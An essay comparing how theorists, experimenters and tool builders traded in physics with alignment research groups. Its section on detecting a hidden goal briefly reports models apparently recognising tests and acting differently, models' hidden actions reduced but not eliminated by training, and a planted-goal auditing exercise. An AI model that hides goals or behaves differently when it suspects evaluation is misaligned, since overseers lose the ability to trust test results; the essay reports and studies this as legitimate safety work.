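String theory was far out of experimenters' reach. The strings would be about 10⁻³³ centimetres long, and they would need six extra dimensions of space, curled up too small to see. Physicists expect quantum gravity to matter at energies nearly a million billion times those of CERN's Large Hadron Collider. To reach those energies, a collider with the same magnets would have to be roughly 2,500 light years around.

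Greenspan (2022), in *Holography, Application, and String Theory's Changing Nature*, traces the separation to the 1960s and 1970s, when theorists ran out of leads from experimenters. The dates only partly fit, because string theory's great expansion began in 1984, a year after the discovery of the W and Z particles. Experiments were succeeding, but they kept confirming a theory physicists already had, so the plentiful data gave theorists few surprises to work on.

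String theorists did have mathematical successes. Elementary particles differ from their mirror images, and theories that allow for this are prone to inconsistencies. In 1984 Schwarz and Michael Green calculated that in string theory the terms that would cause these inconsistencies cancel. In 1996 Andrew Strominger and Cumrun Vafa built a model of a black hole from string theory's ingredients and counted the ways those ingredients could be arranged. They got the same formula for the black hole's entropy that Jacob Bekenstein and Stephen Hawking had derived from thermodynamics in the 1970s. String theorists came to treat calculations like these, which could easily have gone wrong, much as experimenters treat a successful test.

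Theorists had always relied on constraints of this kind. They began to take Weinberg and Salam's theory seriously in 1971 because it was shown to be renormalisable, and within three years experimenters had found the neutral currents it predicted. String theorists also had mathematical reasons to take their theory seriously, but they had no experimental confirmation. In 1986 the theorists Paul Ginsparg and Sheldon Glashow joked that people might one day study superstrings in "schools of divinity".

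String theorists found new partners in mathematicians, who could check a count of curves even though nobody could detect a string. Greenspan quotes Galison as observing that theory students soon divided into those who would work on strings and those who would work on point particles, much as earlier students had divided into theorists and experimenters.

### Whether anything can stand in for experiment

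In the early 2000s theorists found at least 10⁵⁰⁰ ways to curl up string theory's extra dimensions, each of which would produce a universe with different properties. Hopes of deriving our universe from the theory faded. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist, calls string theory "not even wrong" because nobody can test it. In 2014 the cosmologists George Ellis and Joe Silk urged physicists to insist on testability.

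The philosopher Richard Dawid, who has developed the fullest defence, gives three reasons why physicists might trust an untested theory. The first is that they have searched hard for alternatives and found none. The second is that the theory explains things it wasn't designed to explain, such as black hole entropy. The third is that earlier theories physicists adopted because they had no alternative, such as the standard model of particle physics, later passed experimental tests.

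These are observations about how research has gone, and string theory itself doesn't predict them, so Dawid calls the support they give "non-empirical confirmation". As Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, explains, "confirmation" means only that evidence *E* raises the probability of a hypothesis *H*:

*P*(*H*|*E*) > *P*(*H*).

Here *H* is the claim that the theory is viable, meaning it would agree with all the data anyone could collect within some range, such as below a certain energy.

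Suppose, purely for illustration, that a physicist gives a theory a 10 per cent chance of being viable. If it is viable, a long search has an 80 per cent chance of turning up no good alternative. If it isn't, the chance is 40 per cent. When the search finds nothing, the theory's probability rises to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 0.18.

The failed search nearly doubles the theory's chances, although the theory is still probably wrong. But suppose hardly anyone looked for alternatives because most of the jobs were in string theory. The search would then have, say, an 80 per cent chance of failing whether or not the theory was viable, so the theory's probability would stay at 10 per cent. Dawid's first argument therefore depends on whether rival approaches have had a fair chance, and string theorists are badly placed to judge that on their own.

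Carlo Rovelli, who works on a rival approach, argues in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation* (2016) that alternatives do exist. He also accuses Dawid of blurring the difference between deciding that a theory is worth pursuing and establishing that everyone can rely on it. Dawid replies that he never claimed non-empirical arguments were conclusive, but he does think they can make a theory probable, not merely worth pursuing.

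van Dongen (2021), in *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics*, finds problems on both sides. Dawid's third argument fits general relativity badly, because Einstein was checking his theory against Mercury's orbit as he developed it, and alternatives were in circulation. But a strict demand for testability would have excluded Copernicus, whose theory nobody could meaningfully test from 1543 until Galileo observed the phases of Venus in 1610. Van Dongen thinks the dispute is really about who counts as a proper physicist.

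Dawid's arguments can justify working on string theory, and perhaps some confidence in it, but they have not compelled people who dislike the theory to accept it, as the data compelled Cline to accept neutral currents. String theorists seem to recognize this. In *String theory can survive even without empirical evidence*, Dawid says that in public they now tend to defend the theory as worth pursuing and say less about whether it is correct.

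The newest arguments are mathematical too. Theorists using a method called bootstrapping start from principles such as unitarity and work out which formulas satisfy them. In August 2025 Clifford Cheung and three collaborators assumed, among other things, that particles in very energetic collisions do not concentrate their energy at ever smaller points. The only formulas that fitted were Veneziano's and its counterpart for closed strings. Woit called this "sophistry", because theorists already knew that strings behave this way. In January 2026 Henriette Elvang and two collaborators reached Veneziano's formula from an ordinary particle theory, but only in an approximation, and the theory has much more symmetry than the real world. Cheung told Physics World, in *String theory may be inevitable as a unified theory of physics*, that this kind of work can't verify string theory.

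Wolchover (2026) writes in *Are Strings Still Our Best Hope for a Theory of Everything?* that the typical high-energy theorist at a prestigious university still thinks string theory has a good chance of being at least partly right, but that the field has become "siloed" between those who think it worth studying and those who don't. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) polled 1,675 people, mostly readers of an American Physical Society magazine and members of the society, and found that about 19 per cent favoured string theory. The figure is rough because anyone could answer, but it suggests that string theorists' standards have persuaded their close colleagues much more than they have persuaded other physicists.

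### Holography and the return to measurement

String theorists resumed exchange with experimenters through holography, a route few had planned. In 1998 Juan Maldacena published a detailed argument that a string theory in a certain curved space is equivalent to a theory of particles, without gravity, on the boundary of that space. Physicists call this equivalence holography because a hologram also stores a three-dimensional scene on a flat surface. Nobody has proved that it holds in general, but it is useful when the particles interact too strongly for anyone to solve their equations directly. Physicists can then solve the problem on the gravity side, which can be as simple as a black hole, and use a "dictionary" of matching quantities to translate the answer back.

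In 2001 Dam Thanh Son, originally a nuclear physicist, worked with Andrei Starinets and Giuseppe Policastro on quark–gluon plasma, the hot fluid that forms when experimenters smash gold nuclei together. They used a black hole to calculate the viscosity of a similar, simpler fluid. String theorists took little notice. Then in 2004 Son, Starinets and Pavel Kovtun proposed a lower limit on the ratio of a fluid's viscosity *η* to its entropy per unit volume *s*:

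*η*/*s* ≥ *ħ* / 4π*k*,

where *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. For water at room temperature, the ratio is nearly 400 times the limit. In 2005 experimenters at Brookhaven's heavy-ion collider found that the plasma came close to the limit, which made it an almost perfect fluid.

Nuclear physicists knew that the calculation was for a more symmetrical theory than QCD. Many accepted it anyway, because they had few other methods and could compare the answer with a measurement. The agreement between the two didn't show whether strings are the basic constituents of matter, but physicists could use the calculation without knowing that.

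Condensed-matter physicists, who study solids and liquids, were harder to persuade. In 2010 Hong Liu and four other high-energy theorists used black holes to model "strange metals", whose electrical behaviour the usual theory of metals doesn't explain. Their method assumes a degree of symmetry that no real metal has. Even a sympathetic manual for students has a section called "The Large N Delusion", after the number *N*, which the method treats as very large.

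In a 2012 article Liu argued that a simple model could still guide physicists' intuition. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate in condensed-matter physics, objected that Liu had focused on one property of strange metals and ignored others that mattered more. He thought the experimental facts already left little room for speculation. Liu replied that the approach was worth pursuing whether or not physicists found a conventional explanation. Subir Sachdev, a condensed-matter physicist, did more to win colleagues over by relating the black hole description to a model they already used for metals. A few younger researchers have since trained in both fields, according to Greenspan, who has a doctorate in holography and is sympathetic to it.

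The different responses of nuclear and condensed-matter physicists support the view that groups trade when each needs something from the other. Nuclear physicists needed a method and had a measurement that could check it, whereas condensed-matter physicists already had plenty of data and several theories of their own. String theorists kept their own standards for work on quantum gravity, but for these exchanges they had to calculate something that another group cared about and could check.

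### The loss of the Super Collider

American particle physicists proposed the Superconducting Super Collider in 1983. The ring, planned for Texas, was to be more than 50 miles around and collide protons at 40 trillion electronvolts, about three times the energy the LHC has reached. According to AIP's *Looking Back* (1993), early descriptions put the cost at a little over $4 billion. The estimate was roughly $6 billion after allowing for inflation, according to Engineering & Science (1995), and it eventually passed $10 billion. Congress cancelled the project in October 1993, after the federal government and Texas had spent more than $2 billion.

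Anderson had also opposed the Superconducting Super Collider (SSC). He wrote in *The Case Against the SSC* that he objected to it only because it competed for resources he thought other fields needed more. There was also some resentment between particle physics and condensed-matter physics. One distinguished particle theorist liked to call condensed-matter work "squalid state physics". *The SSC Deserves Better Criticism*, a reply from the collider's side printed in The Scientist, complained that Anderson had made similar arguments against Fermilab around 1970 and that all his projections had been wrong.

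The evidence that condensed-matter physicists caused the collider's cancellation is weak. Steven Weinberg testified for the project at the same Senate hearing where Anderson testified against it. Weinberg, quoted in the blog post *Anderson 90th*, recalls Anderson's testimony as "so scrupulously honest" that it probably helped the project. CHSTM's *Michael Riordan, UC Santa Cruz*, which announces a talk by the historian, lists the causes as budget austerity, cost overruns, close scrutiny by Congress, a lack of major foreign contributions, waning support from the president and a public perception of mismanagement. Riordan (2000), in *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider*, also stresses the end of the Cold War, after which Congress cared more about cutting the deficit.

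Particle physicists bear some of the blame for the demise of the Superconducting Super Collider. Physics Today's *A Bridge Too Far* concludes that the project was beyond their capacity to manage and that a smaller collider would have been much more achievable. Riordan notes elsewhere that overseers often complained that the laboratory had no fully validated system for controlling costs and schedules.

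Hsu reports in *Supercollider's Cancellation Changes Physicists' Lives* that the cancellation was a "paralyzing blow" that closed off whole areas of study at Harvard and around the country. Theorists, experimenters and builders all lost by it, so they had little reason to turn on one another. They could also still use other machines. Physicists found the top quark at Fermilab's older collider in 1995, and many American experimenters later joined the LHC. The United States lost its lead and physicists had to wait years longer for higher energies, but particle physics did not split.

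The deeper division was between particle physicists and condensed-matter physicists. Anderson's colleagues would have gained little from the collider's results, so they had little reason to support it at their own expense.

### Exchange without discoveries at the LHC

Experimenters at the LHC found the Higgs particle in 2012, which completed the standard model. They have found no elementary particles outside that model. Many theorists had hoped they would find evidence of supersymmetry, in which every known particle has a partner, usually a heavier one.

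Experimenters can still give theorists something when they find nothing. Suppose a search has no background and records no events. If a theory predicts three events on average, the chance of seeing none is e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. By the usual convention, experimenters exclude any theory that predicts more than three. They can publish this as a limit on *σ*, which measures how readily collisions produce the new particle:

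*σ* < 3 / (*L* × *ε*),

where *L* measures how many collisions the machine has supplied and *ε* is the fraction of the new events that the search would pick out. If experimenters double the data or the efficiency, the limit becomes twice as strict. A theorist can apply it to a new model years later by working out *ε* for that model, and phenomenologists do a great deal of this work.

Theorists can often keep supersymmetry by making the partner particles heavier. Van Dongen describes physicists adjusting the theory's parameters several times as searches failed, and quotes the theorist Hermann Nicolai as saying in 2017, "Many of my colleagues are desperate." A limit excludes particular versions of a theory but rarely helps theorists decide what to try next.

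Two apparent surprises gave theorists more to work on. Around 2021, one of the LHC's experiments had signs that certain mesons decayed into electrons and muons at different rates, and theorists proposed new particles called leptoquarks to explain them. In December 2022, the experimenters reported that they had mistaken some hadrons for electrons, and that the effect disappeared when they corrected the error. Experimenters at Fermilab measured a value for the muon's magnetism that disagreed with the standard prediction. That gap had largely closed by 2025, chiefly because theorists had revised the prediction. In each case, one group corrected its own work, even though many physicists would have preferred a discovery.

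In a 2025 poll by Afshordi and colleagues, few respondents backed WIMPs, heavy particles that were once the favourite explanation of dark matter. The most common answer was a mixture of explanations. Afshordi and colleagues think the failure to find supersymmetry may partly explain the low support for WIMPs.

Experimenters' exchange with engineers depends much less on discoveries. Galison describes them discussing the gas in a detector, the failure rate of its circuits and how well its parts withstand radiation, and leaving out the Higgs and supersymmetry. CERN planned to stop the collider in 2026 for several years of upgrades that would supply far more collisions at about the same energy. Theorists and experimenters at the LHC therefore still exchange results, but theorists learn less from each one than they did in the 1970s.

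### A merger after success, and fields that died

Before gravitational-wave physicists made their first detection in 2015, astronomers resented the word "observatory" in LIGO's name and complained that it was a physics experiment. Once LIGO was detecting waves, it really was an observatory. Collins and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the two communities were starting to merge and would soon be one enterprise with no trade between its parts.

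That August, LIGO and its European partner Virgo detected two neutron stars colliding, and astronomers at about 70 observatories studied the light and other radiation from the collision. This supports the prediction, since both groups now had data on the same objects. But Collins and colleagues were writing within two years of the first detection, so they were partly guessing. Two fields can also merge without their specialists becoming alike, since people who build LIGO's mirrors still need different skills and standards from people who model neutron stars.

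Hybrid fields can also fail. Neutronics combined the work of nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists, and some linguists think that having three parent languages helps a mixed language to last. Yet neutronics disappeared as a separate discipline, and Galison doesn't explain why. Reactor engineers still use the word for calculating how neutrons spread through a reactor, which suggests that one parent field absorbed the useful part and researchers in the others didn't need a field for it. By contrast, Galison points to nanotechnology laboratories, where atomic physicists, chemists, electrical engineers and molecular biologists together build objects a billionth of a metre across. These may have lasted longer because no one parent field could do the work alone, but two cases are too few to show that.

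### Lost data, lost money and displaced standards

| Case | What people exchanged | What changed | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| String theory | Formulas and hadron data at first, later mathematics | The theory moved beyond the reach of any machine | Lost data, then a change of standards |
| Super Collider | Designs, and the promise of shared data | Congress cancelled the machine | Lost money |
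| LHC since 2012 | Predictions and limits | Searches found no new particles | Less informative data, though exchange continues |
| Gravitational waves | Alerts and astronomical knowledge | Detections became common | New shared data, leading to a merger |
| Neutronics | Methods for working with neutrons | Reactor engineers kept the useful part | Probably absorption |

String theory is the only case here in which one standard clearly displaced another. String theorists came to accept mathematical consistency in place of measurement after their theory had moved beyond the reach of experiments, but they never persuaded experimenters to do the same. Losing funding did less lasting damage to relations between the groups, because they could move to another machine. A group with jobs and new partners can survive for decades without data, but it remains part of a common field only if it keeps producing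 some results that the other groups can use or check.

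## Theorists, experimenters and tool builders in AI alignment

The conditions that kept physics together concern relations between groups, so they can apply to AI alignment only if alignment has similar groups. Alignment researchers mostly study neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training. Nobody chooses these numbers by hand, so developers can't tell what a model will do just by reading its code. Researchers can learn more by proving theorems, running experiments and building measuring tools.

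### Three possible groups

Theory came first in AI alignment. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California turned from public outreach to the mathematics of idealised agents, a subject now called agent foundations. Other theorists use learning theory, the study of how a system generalises from examples, or complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. Complexity theory helps them study how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In one proposal, two systems debate a question in front of a weaker judge, and theorists try to determine which questions the judge would get right.

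In 2026 researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, a group that works on learning theory, started a nonprofit called Resolution. They explain in *Resolution (fka Sequent)* that they want principled reasons to expect a model that behaves well in tests to behave well in situations nobody can easily control. One such reason would be an asymptotic guarantee. Let *P*(*n*) be the chance that a system behaves unsafely after an amount *n* of training, and let *δ* be the largest chance anyone would tolerate. The guarantee is that, for some number *N*,

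*P*(*n*) ≤ *δ* whenever *n* ≥ *N*.

The theorem may not give the value of *N*, which could be more training than any computer could do. Theorists have proved such results for some learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and Resolution's founders don't aim to prove one for neural networks. They plan to make simplifying assumptions about training and then make real training match those assumptions as closely as they can.

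Theorists have their own meetings. Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025), in *Announcing*, opened applications for a conference of about 35 people on the mathematics of agency, in Pittsburgh from 2 to 6 March 2026. On 2 and 3 March more than 200 people met in London to discuss interpretability, oversight, evaluation and governance (*London Alignment Workshop 2026*, 2026). The overlap may have been accidental, but it suggests that the organisers did not expect many people to want to attend both. *Announcing ILIADIII* advertised a conference with a mathematical focus for 150 to 200 people that August. Its organisers also run a three-month fellowship in applied mathematics for alignment (*Announcing Iliad's Fall 2026 Programs*).

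Experimenters train models or test existing ones, and record how the models behave. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reported that a new kind of training had reduced models' hidden actions about thirtyfold but had not eliminated them. Such work often appears first as a preprint or on a company's website, and some of it later reaches machine-learning conferences. AAAI (2025), a long-established AI society, gave alignment a special track at its 2025 conference. Apollo's head, Marius Hobbhahn, complains in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which "at the frontier is like three years in the rest of the world".

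Some tool builders work on interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of tools that let outsiders look inside some of its models. In May 2026 Anthropic published natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activations (the numbers it computes while working on an answer) into readable text. Other builders write evaluation software, for example to test whether a model does damage when it controls a computer.

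Newcomers can choose between theory and experiment when they apply for training. MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, lists seven tracks in its invitation *Autumn 2026*, including an empirical and a theoretical track but none for tool building. Applicants may choose more than one. The three groups compare roughly as follows.

| | Where they publish | Common way in | What they accept as a result |
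|---|---|---|---|
| Theorists | Online forums, preprints, a new journal | Mathematics, physics, theoretical computer science | A proof, a counterexample or a precise argument |
| Experimenters | Preprints, company reports, machine-learning conferences | Machine learning, AI companies, MATS's empirical track | An effect in trained models that persists when the test changes |
| Tool builders | Much the same, plus released software | Machine learning, software engineering | A measurement that finds what researchers already know is there |

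The best evidence that these standards differ comes from *The Alignment Journal*, whose editors have written theirs down. *An Alignment Journal*, an early plan for it, criticizes academic venues as slow and opaque, and forums as lacking depth and filtering. By 2026 the journal had a board and was inviting selected papers. The editors want claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". They reject benchmark papers without review, along with tests of a model's capabilities or tendencies that bring no conceptual advance. They also reject interpretability papers that report findings about a model without a formal claim about what such findings can establish.

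Many papers by experimenters and tool builders would fail these rules, however careful the work. But the editors welcome rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced models, so they are not trying to keep experimenters out.

### What would show that a model has a hidden goal

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model is secretly pursuing a goal nobody intended. A theorist would first need a definition of a goal that applies to a neural network, and would then want a proof that a certain kind of training can't produce hidden goals, or a counterexample showing that it can. A proof would cover models nobody has built yet, but only if their training met its assumptions.

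An experimenter would put the model in situations where a hidden goal ought to affect what it does. If *n* independent tests find no behaviour caused by such a goal, the usual 95 per cent upper limit on how often it occurs is about 3/*n*, or about 0.3 per cent after a thousand tests. This holds only if the tests resemble real use and the model doesn't behave differently when it detects a test. Anthropic had reason to worry about this with Claude Opus 4.6, because Anthropic's natural language autoencoders indicated that the model classed the interaction as a test in 16 to 26 per cent of benchmark transcripts, but in less than 1 per cent of real traffic.

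A tool builder would want to look for the goal inside the model, but would first have to show that the tool works. One way is to plant a goal and see whether people who don't know what it is can find it, as Anthropic's researchers did in an exercise they published in March 2025. The builder also needs to know how often the tool raises a false alarm. Suppose, for illustration, that it flags 90 per cent of models with a hidden goal and 5 per cent of the rest, and that one model in a hundred has such a goal. The chance that a flagged model really has one is then

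(0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.15.

Physicists make similar demands of detectors. Galison notes that they ask whether an imaging detector distorts its pictures and what share of events a counting detector misses. But physicists can often calibrate a detector with known particles. Alignment researchers can test a tool on a goal they have planted in a model, but that goal may be easier to find than one that arises by itself.

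Each group could reasonably find the others' evidence incomplete. Resolution's founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", but they also admit that their theories will be simplified and that another experiment could therefore always add to the confidence a proof gives. An experimenter could agree about these limits and still reject the claim that a proof is worth that many experiments.

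Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that the whole field needs stricter standards than ordinary machine learning because researchers have to show that dangerous behaviour is absent. In a pilot check of ten papers, Navaie found that nine discussed their limitations seriously and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim. Navaie classified the papers alone, and with so small a sample the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent. The papers covered training from human feedback, safety testing, interpretability and robustness, so the result doesn't apply to theorists, but it suggests that experimenters and tool builders do not yet normally require confirmation by a second team.

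### What studies of the field have measured

Several people have tried to map the field, but they divided it in other ways. One dataset lists 323 events, such as grants, publications and the founding of organisations, across 18 research directions from 2005 to June 2026. Between 2005 and 2013, 67 per cent of the events belonged to "foundations and strategy", which includes agent foundations and forecasting. That share fell to 6 per cent in 2024–26, when technical safety work made up about 60 per cent.

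These figures are only weak evidence that experimenters are displacing theorists, because the first period contains nine events and 67 per cent means six of them. The figures also depend on what the compiler happened to record. The last entry for agent foundations is MIRI's move away from technical research in 2024, although theorists were organising an agent foundations conference for March 2026. The dataset puts interpretability, evaluation and most experiments in one family, so it can't show whether tool builders differ from experimenters.

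Social science PhD students took a different approach in *What Holds AI Safety Together*. They chose 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 that researchers regard as important, and linked everyone who had written a paper together. So that papers with long author lists wouldn't dominate, they gave each pair of authors on a paper with *n* authors a link of strength

1 / √(*n* − 1).

Two people who write a paper with no one else get a link with a weight of 1, while any two of fifty co-authors get one with a weight of 1/7. More than 95 per cent of the 1,815 authors belonged to a single connected network. This is less impressive given that the papers had at least nine authors each on average, and one shared author is enough to connect two whole teams.

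Authors with more than one affiliation made up less than 10 per cent of the total but over 60 per cent of those who scored highest for connecting others. Most had moved between universities and companies in mid-career. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers but were less central to the network than the leading universities. A reader objected that 200 papers was too few, since MATS alone had contributed to about 185, and that universities might look central only because fellowship programmes use their staff as mentors. The students agreed that both points needed checking.

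They concluded that AI safety looks like a trading zone. *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper presented in August 2026, reaches the same conclusion from a selection of safety experiments, a map of collaborations and a study of job advertisements. It calls AI safety a "space between fields" and argues that its ambiguities are productive, not signs of immaturity. But in both studies the trading parties are whole organizations, such as universities, companies, nonprofits and (in the sociology paper) governments, so a theorist and an experimenter at the same company would count as one party.

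Other observers have described the field as a single close community. Valenzuela and Harding (2024) report in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* that the researcher Shazeda Ahmed, speaking at a Stanford workshop in 2023, called AI safety an "epistemic culture" with its own terms, source texts and claims to knowledge. Ahmed said the Alignment Forum, a website that limits who may contribute, serves as a substitute for a journal. The publication Transformer reports that working on alignment professionally isn't enough to join the forum, because applicants must first earn the trust of existing members. When the AI professor David Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they avoided mainstream publication, a common answer was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

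These accounts show a boundary around the field. A strong boundary could hide differences within the field or make them easier to tolerate. Traweek found something similar among particle physicists, who disagreed about detectors but shared a sense of belonging to an elite.

The most dramatic figure about division concerns the split between AI safety and AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as biased software. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and reported that 83.1 per cent of collaborations joined authors on the same side. The figure does not measure divisions within AI safety, so an agent theorist and someone who tests models for deception would be on the same side. The study also left out preprints, which include much of what alignment researchers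 write.

### Whether practices and values travel together

The evidence for separate groups is therefore mainly their meetings, training and written standards, but some researchers' careers count against the division. Paul Christiano, an adviser to the new journal, originated the technique of training models from human feedback, founded a theoretical research centre and launched an evaluation effort that became METR. Geoffrey Irving, another adviser and Resolution's chief scientist, has led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind and also works on the theory of debate. Physicists celebrated Fermi for combining theory and experiment, yet this one alignment journal has at least two advisers with comparable range.

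The theorists are also few. Shallow Review, an online guide to research, lists ten papers under agent foundations. Resolution's founders say that no large alignment organisation focuses on theory, and they plan to employ theorists and experimenters together. American physics in the 1930s was similarly short of theorists.

Galison thinks historians can speak of separate cultures even where the same people do both kinds of work, depending on "how bundled together certain practices are". His example is nuclear magnetic resonance, the effect behind MRI scanners, which Robert Pound and Edward Purcell studied just after the Second World War. They did both theory and experiment, but their theory came from long-established electrodynamics and basic quantum mechanics, while their instruments drew on recent radar work. Christiano's and Irving's careers therefore don't settle whether theory and experiment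 are separate cultures in alignment.

By this test, theory and experiment in alignment look like different bundles. Daniel Murfet, who gave up a tenured post in mathematics to work on learning theory, brought methods that connect alignment to algebra and geometry. People who learn those methods tend to meet mathematicians and to value results that don't depend on a particular model. Experimenters need engineering skills and large models, and they are closer to the AI companies. They also value speed and relevance to the latest systems, which a theorist may consider distractions.

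It is much less clear that these bundles are stable. MIRI was a centre of agent foundations for about a decade and then left technical research. Training from human feedback began as alignment work, but companies adopted it so widely that the number of preprints on it and related methods, as counted by a keyword search, rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Most of this work is now ordinary machine learning. A subculture can survive the loss of one organisation or method, but alignment researchers have had little time to show that theirs would.

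On this evidence, theorists and experimenters in alignment already have different standards and partly different venues, but not yet the separate careers that physicists had by the late twentieth century. A better test could follow Barboni's comparison of successive papers in particle physics, which Galison used to show how rarely people changed detectors. Someone could classify each alignment researcher's papers as theory, experiment or tool building and count how often people switch. The existing network studies have much of the necessary data but have sorted authors by employer or topic.

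### Whether tool builders are a group of their own

Interpretability researchers have the strongest claim to be a third group. They share the aim of explaining a model's behaviour by what happens inside it, and since 2024 several small companies have specialised in this work. Galison holds that tools "both shape and carry values and meanings", which fits interpretability well, since people who build its tools usually think that observing behaviour isn't enough. Outsiders' complaints are also evidence of a separate culture. According to Transformer, researchers who study language software say that newcomers to interpretability ignore the established venues and keep reinventing existing methods.

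Interpretability researchers run experiments with the tools they build, and many of their papers are about a particular model rather than the tool. People who write evaluation software are even harder to distinguish from experimenters, since they also test models' behaviour from outside and often write a test suite for a single study. They share few techniques with interpretability researchers, so grouping the two as "tool builders" may reflect the comparison with physics more than divisions within alignment research.

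Physics had the same difficulty with Wilson and Glaser, but their skills passed from one detector to the next for decades. Current interpretability research dates from about 2020, and Google DeepMind has already cut back some of its work in the area. For now it makes sense to treat interpretability as a third group that is still forming, and evaluation building as part of experiment.

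## What theory, experiment and tools exchange in alignment research

Alignment researchers can disagree about what counts as proof and still use one another's results. Theorists and people who work with trained models have shared a measure of a network's complexity, a guess about how networks store concepts and a proposal for supervising AI systems through debate, though the three exchanges went quite differently.

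### A number for how degenerate a solution is

Training adjusts the numbers in a network, called its parameters, to reduce its loss, which measures how badly the network fits the data. In a large network, many different parameter settings can have the same low loss. Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, relates learning to the shape of the loss around such settings. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, *λ*.

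To define it, start at a setting where the loss is at a minimum and collect all the nearby settings whose loss is higher by less than a small amount *ε*. Let *V*(*ε*) be the volume they fill. As *ε* shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly as

*V*(*ε*) ∝ *ε*^*λ*.

(The full formula sometimes includes a logarithm as well.)

Suppose a model has one parameter, *w*, and its loss is *w*². The loss is below *ε* when *w* lies between −√*ε* and √*ε*, an interval of length 2*ε*^(1/2), so the exponent *λ* is 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, the interval has length 2*ε*^(1/4), and *λ* is 1/4. For *ε* = 0.0001, the lengths are 0.02 and 0.2, so the second model's parameter has ten times as much room to vary while the loss stays below *ε*. Mathematicians call the second model's minimum more degenerate. A parameter that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to *λ*.

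The coefficient doesn't measure how wide the valley is. A loss of 100*w*² has a much narrower valley than *w*², but both have a coefficient of 1/2.

Watanabe showed why this matters for learning. With *n* training examples, a Bayesian learner, which spreads its belief over all possible settings, favours the region where

*nL* + *λ* log *n*

is lowest, *L* being the loss there. Suppose one region has a loss of 0.11 and a coefficient of 10, and another has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 50. The learner prefers the first, simpler region until it has seen about 43,000 examples, and then switches to the more accurate one. The theory therefore predicts that learning can happen in sudden steps.

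Training a real network instead follows a single path through the possible settings. The usual workaround, described in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), is to treat the neighbourhood of each point on the path as its own small Bayesian model. But nobody has proved that ordinary training tends toward the settings a Bayesian learner would prefer. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) call this a hypothesis with some theoretical and experimental support.

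### Measuring the coefficient in real networks

Nobody can calculate *V*(*ε*) directly for a network with millions of parameters. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, built an estimator that samples the neighbourhood instead. A program starts at the trained setting *w*\* and takes many small steps that combine downhill movement with random noise. It also applies a pull towards *w*\*, so that the walk stays nearby. The estimate is

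*λ̂* = (*n* / log *n*) × (average loss during the walk − loss at *w*\*).

If the pull is weak, the average excess loss is ½ (log *n* / *n*) for *w*² and ¼ (log *n* / *n*) for *w*⁴, so the formula gives the correct coefficients, ½ and ¼. With a million examples, *n* / log *n* is about 72,000, so an average excess loss of 0.001 would give a coefficient of about 72.

Like a new particle detector, the estimator needed calibration. Theorists had recently calculated exact coefficients for deep linear networks, which only multiply matrices, and the estimates matched them in networks of up to 100 million parameters. For more useful networks the true values are unknown, so Lau and colleagues compared estimates only between similar models. In an image classifier, changes to training that improved accuracy on new images also lowered the coefficient, even though the loss on the training images had reached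 zero in most runs.

The estimator can also go wrong, because the walk may diverge or escape to a better minimum. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports that the estimator needed tuning to stay numerically stable.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the coefficient while they trained a small language model with about three million parameters. They marked a boundary wherever the coefficient levelled off, and only then looked for what had changed in the model. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

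| Training steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Which token tends to follow which |
| 900–6,500 | Common longer phrases, and how to use a token's position |
| 6,500–8,500 | To look back at the previous token, the first half of a copying mechanism |
| 8,500–17,000 | To find an earlier use of the current token and predict what followed it |
| After 17,000 | Nothing significant that the researchers could find |

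This result supports the theory, because the coefficient located most of these changes without anyone specifying what to look for. But the evidence is weaker than the table may suggest, since researchers who check several measures of behaviour will probably find something changing in any long stretch of training. Hoogland and colleagues also say they have not shown that changes in degeneracy cause changes in behaviour.

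They were surprised that the coefficient sometimes fell, whereas in the theory's standard examples it rises as the model becomes more accurate. Watanabe's formula allows a fall if the loss stays the same, but they describe a full explanation as an open problem.

### A prediction that worked for the wrong reason

Wang and Murfet tried a harder test, using the theory to choose training data. They trained small models to judge whether brackets were correctly nested, but left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. A model could therefore get every training example right by checking the nesting or by just counting brackets, although the two rules give opposite answers on the omitted sequences.

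Wang and Murfet measured how each kind of example would affect the coefficient of each rule, and used this to design two new sets of training data. They trained 100 models on each set:

| Training data | Intended effect | Average accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 31% |
| With extra "almost nested" sequences | Make nesting more complex | 0.4% |
| With extra "almost equal" sequences | Make counting more complex | 49.7% |

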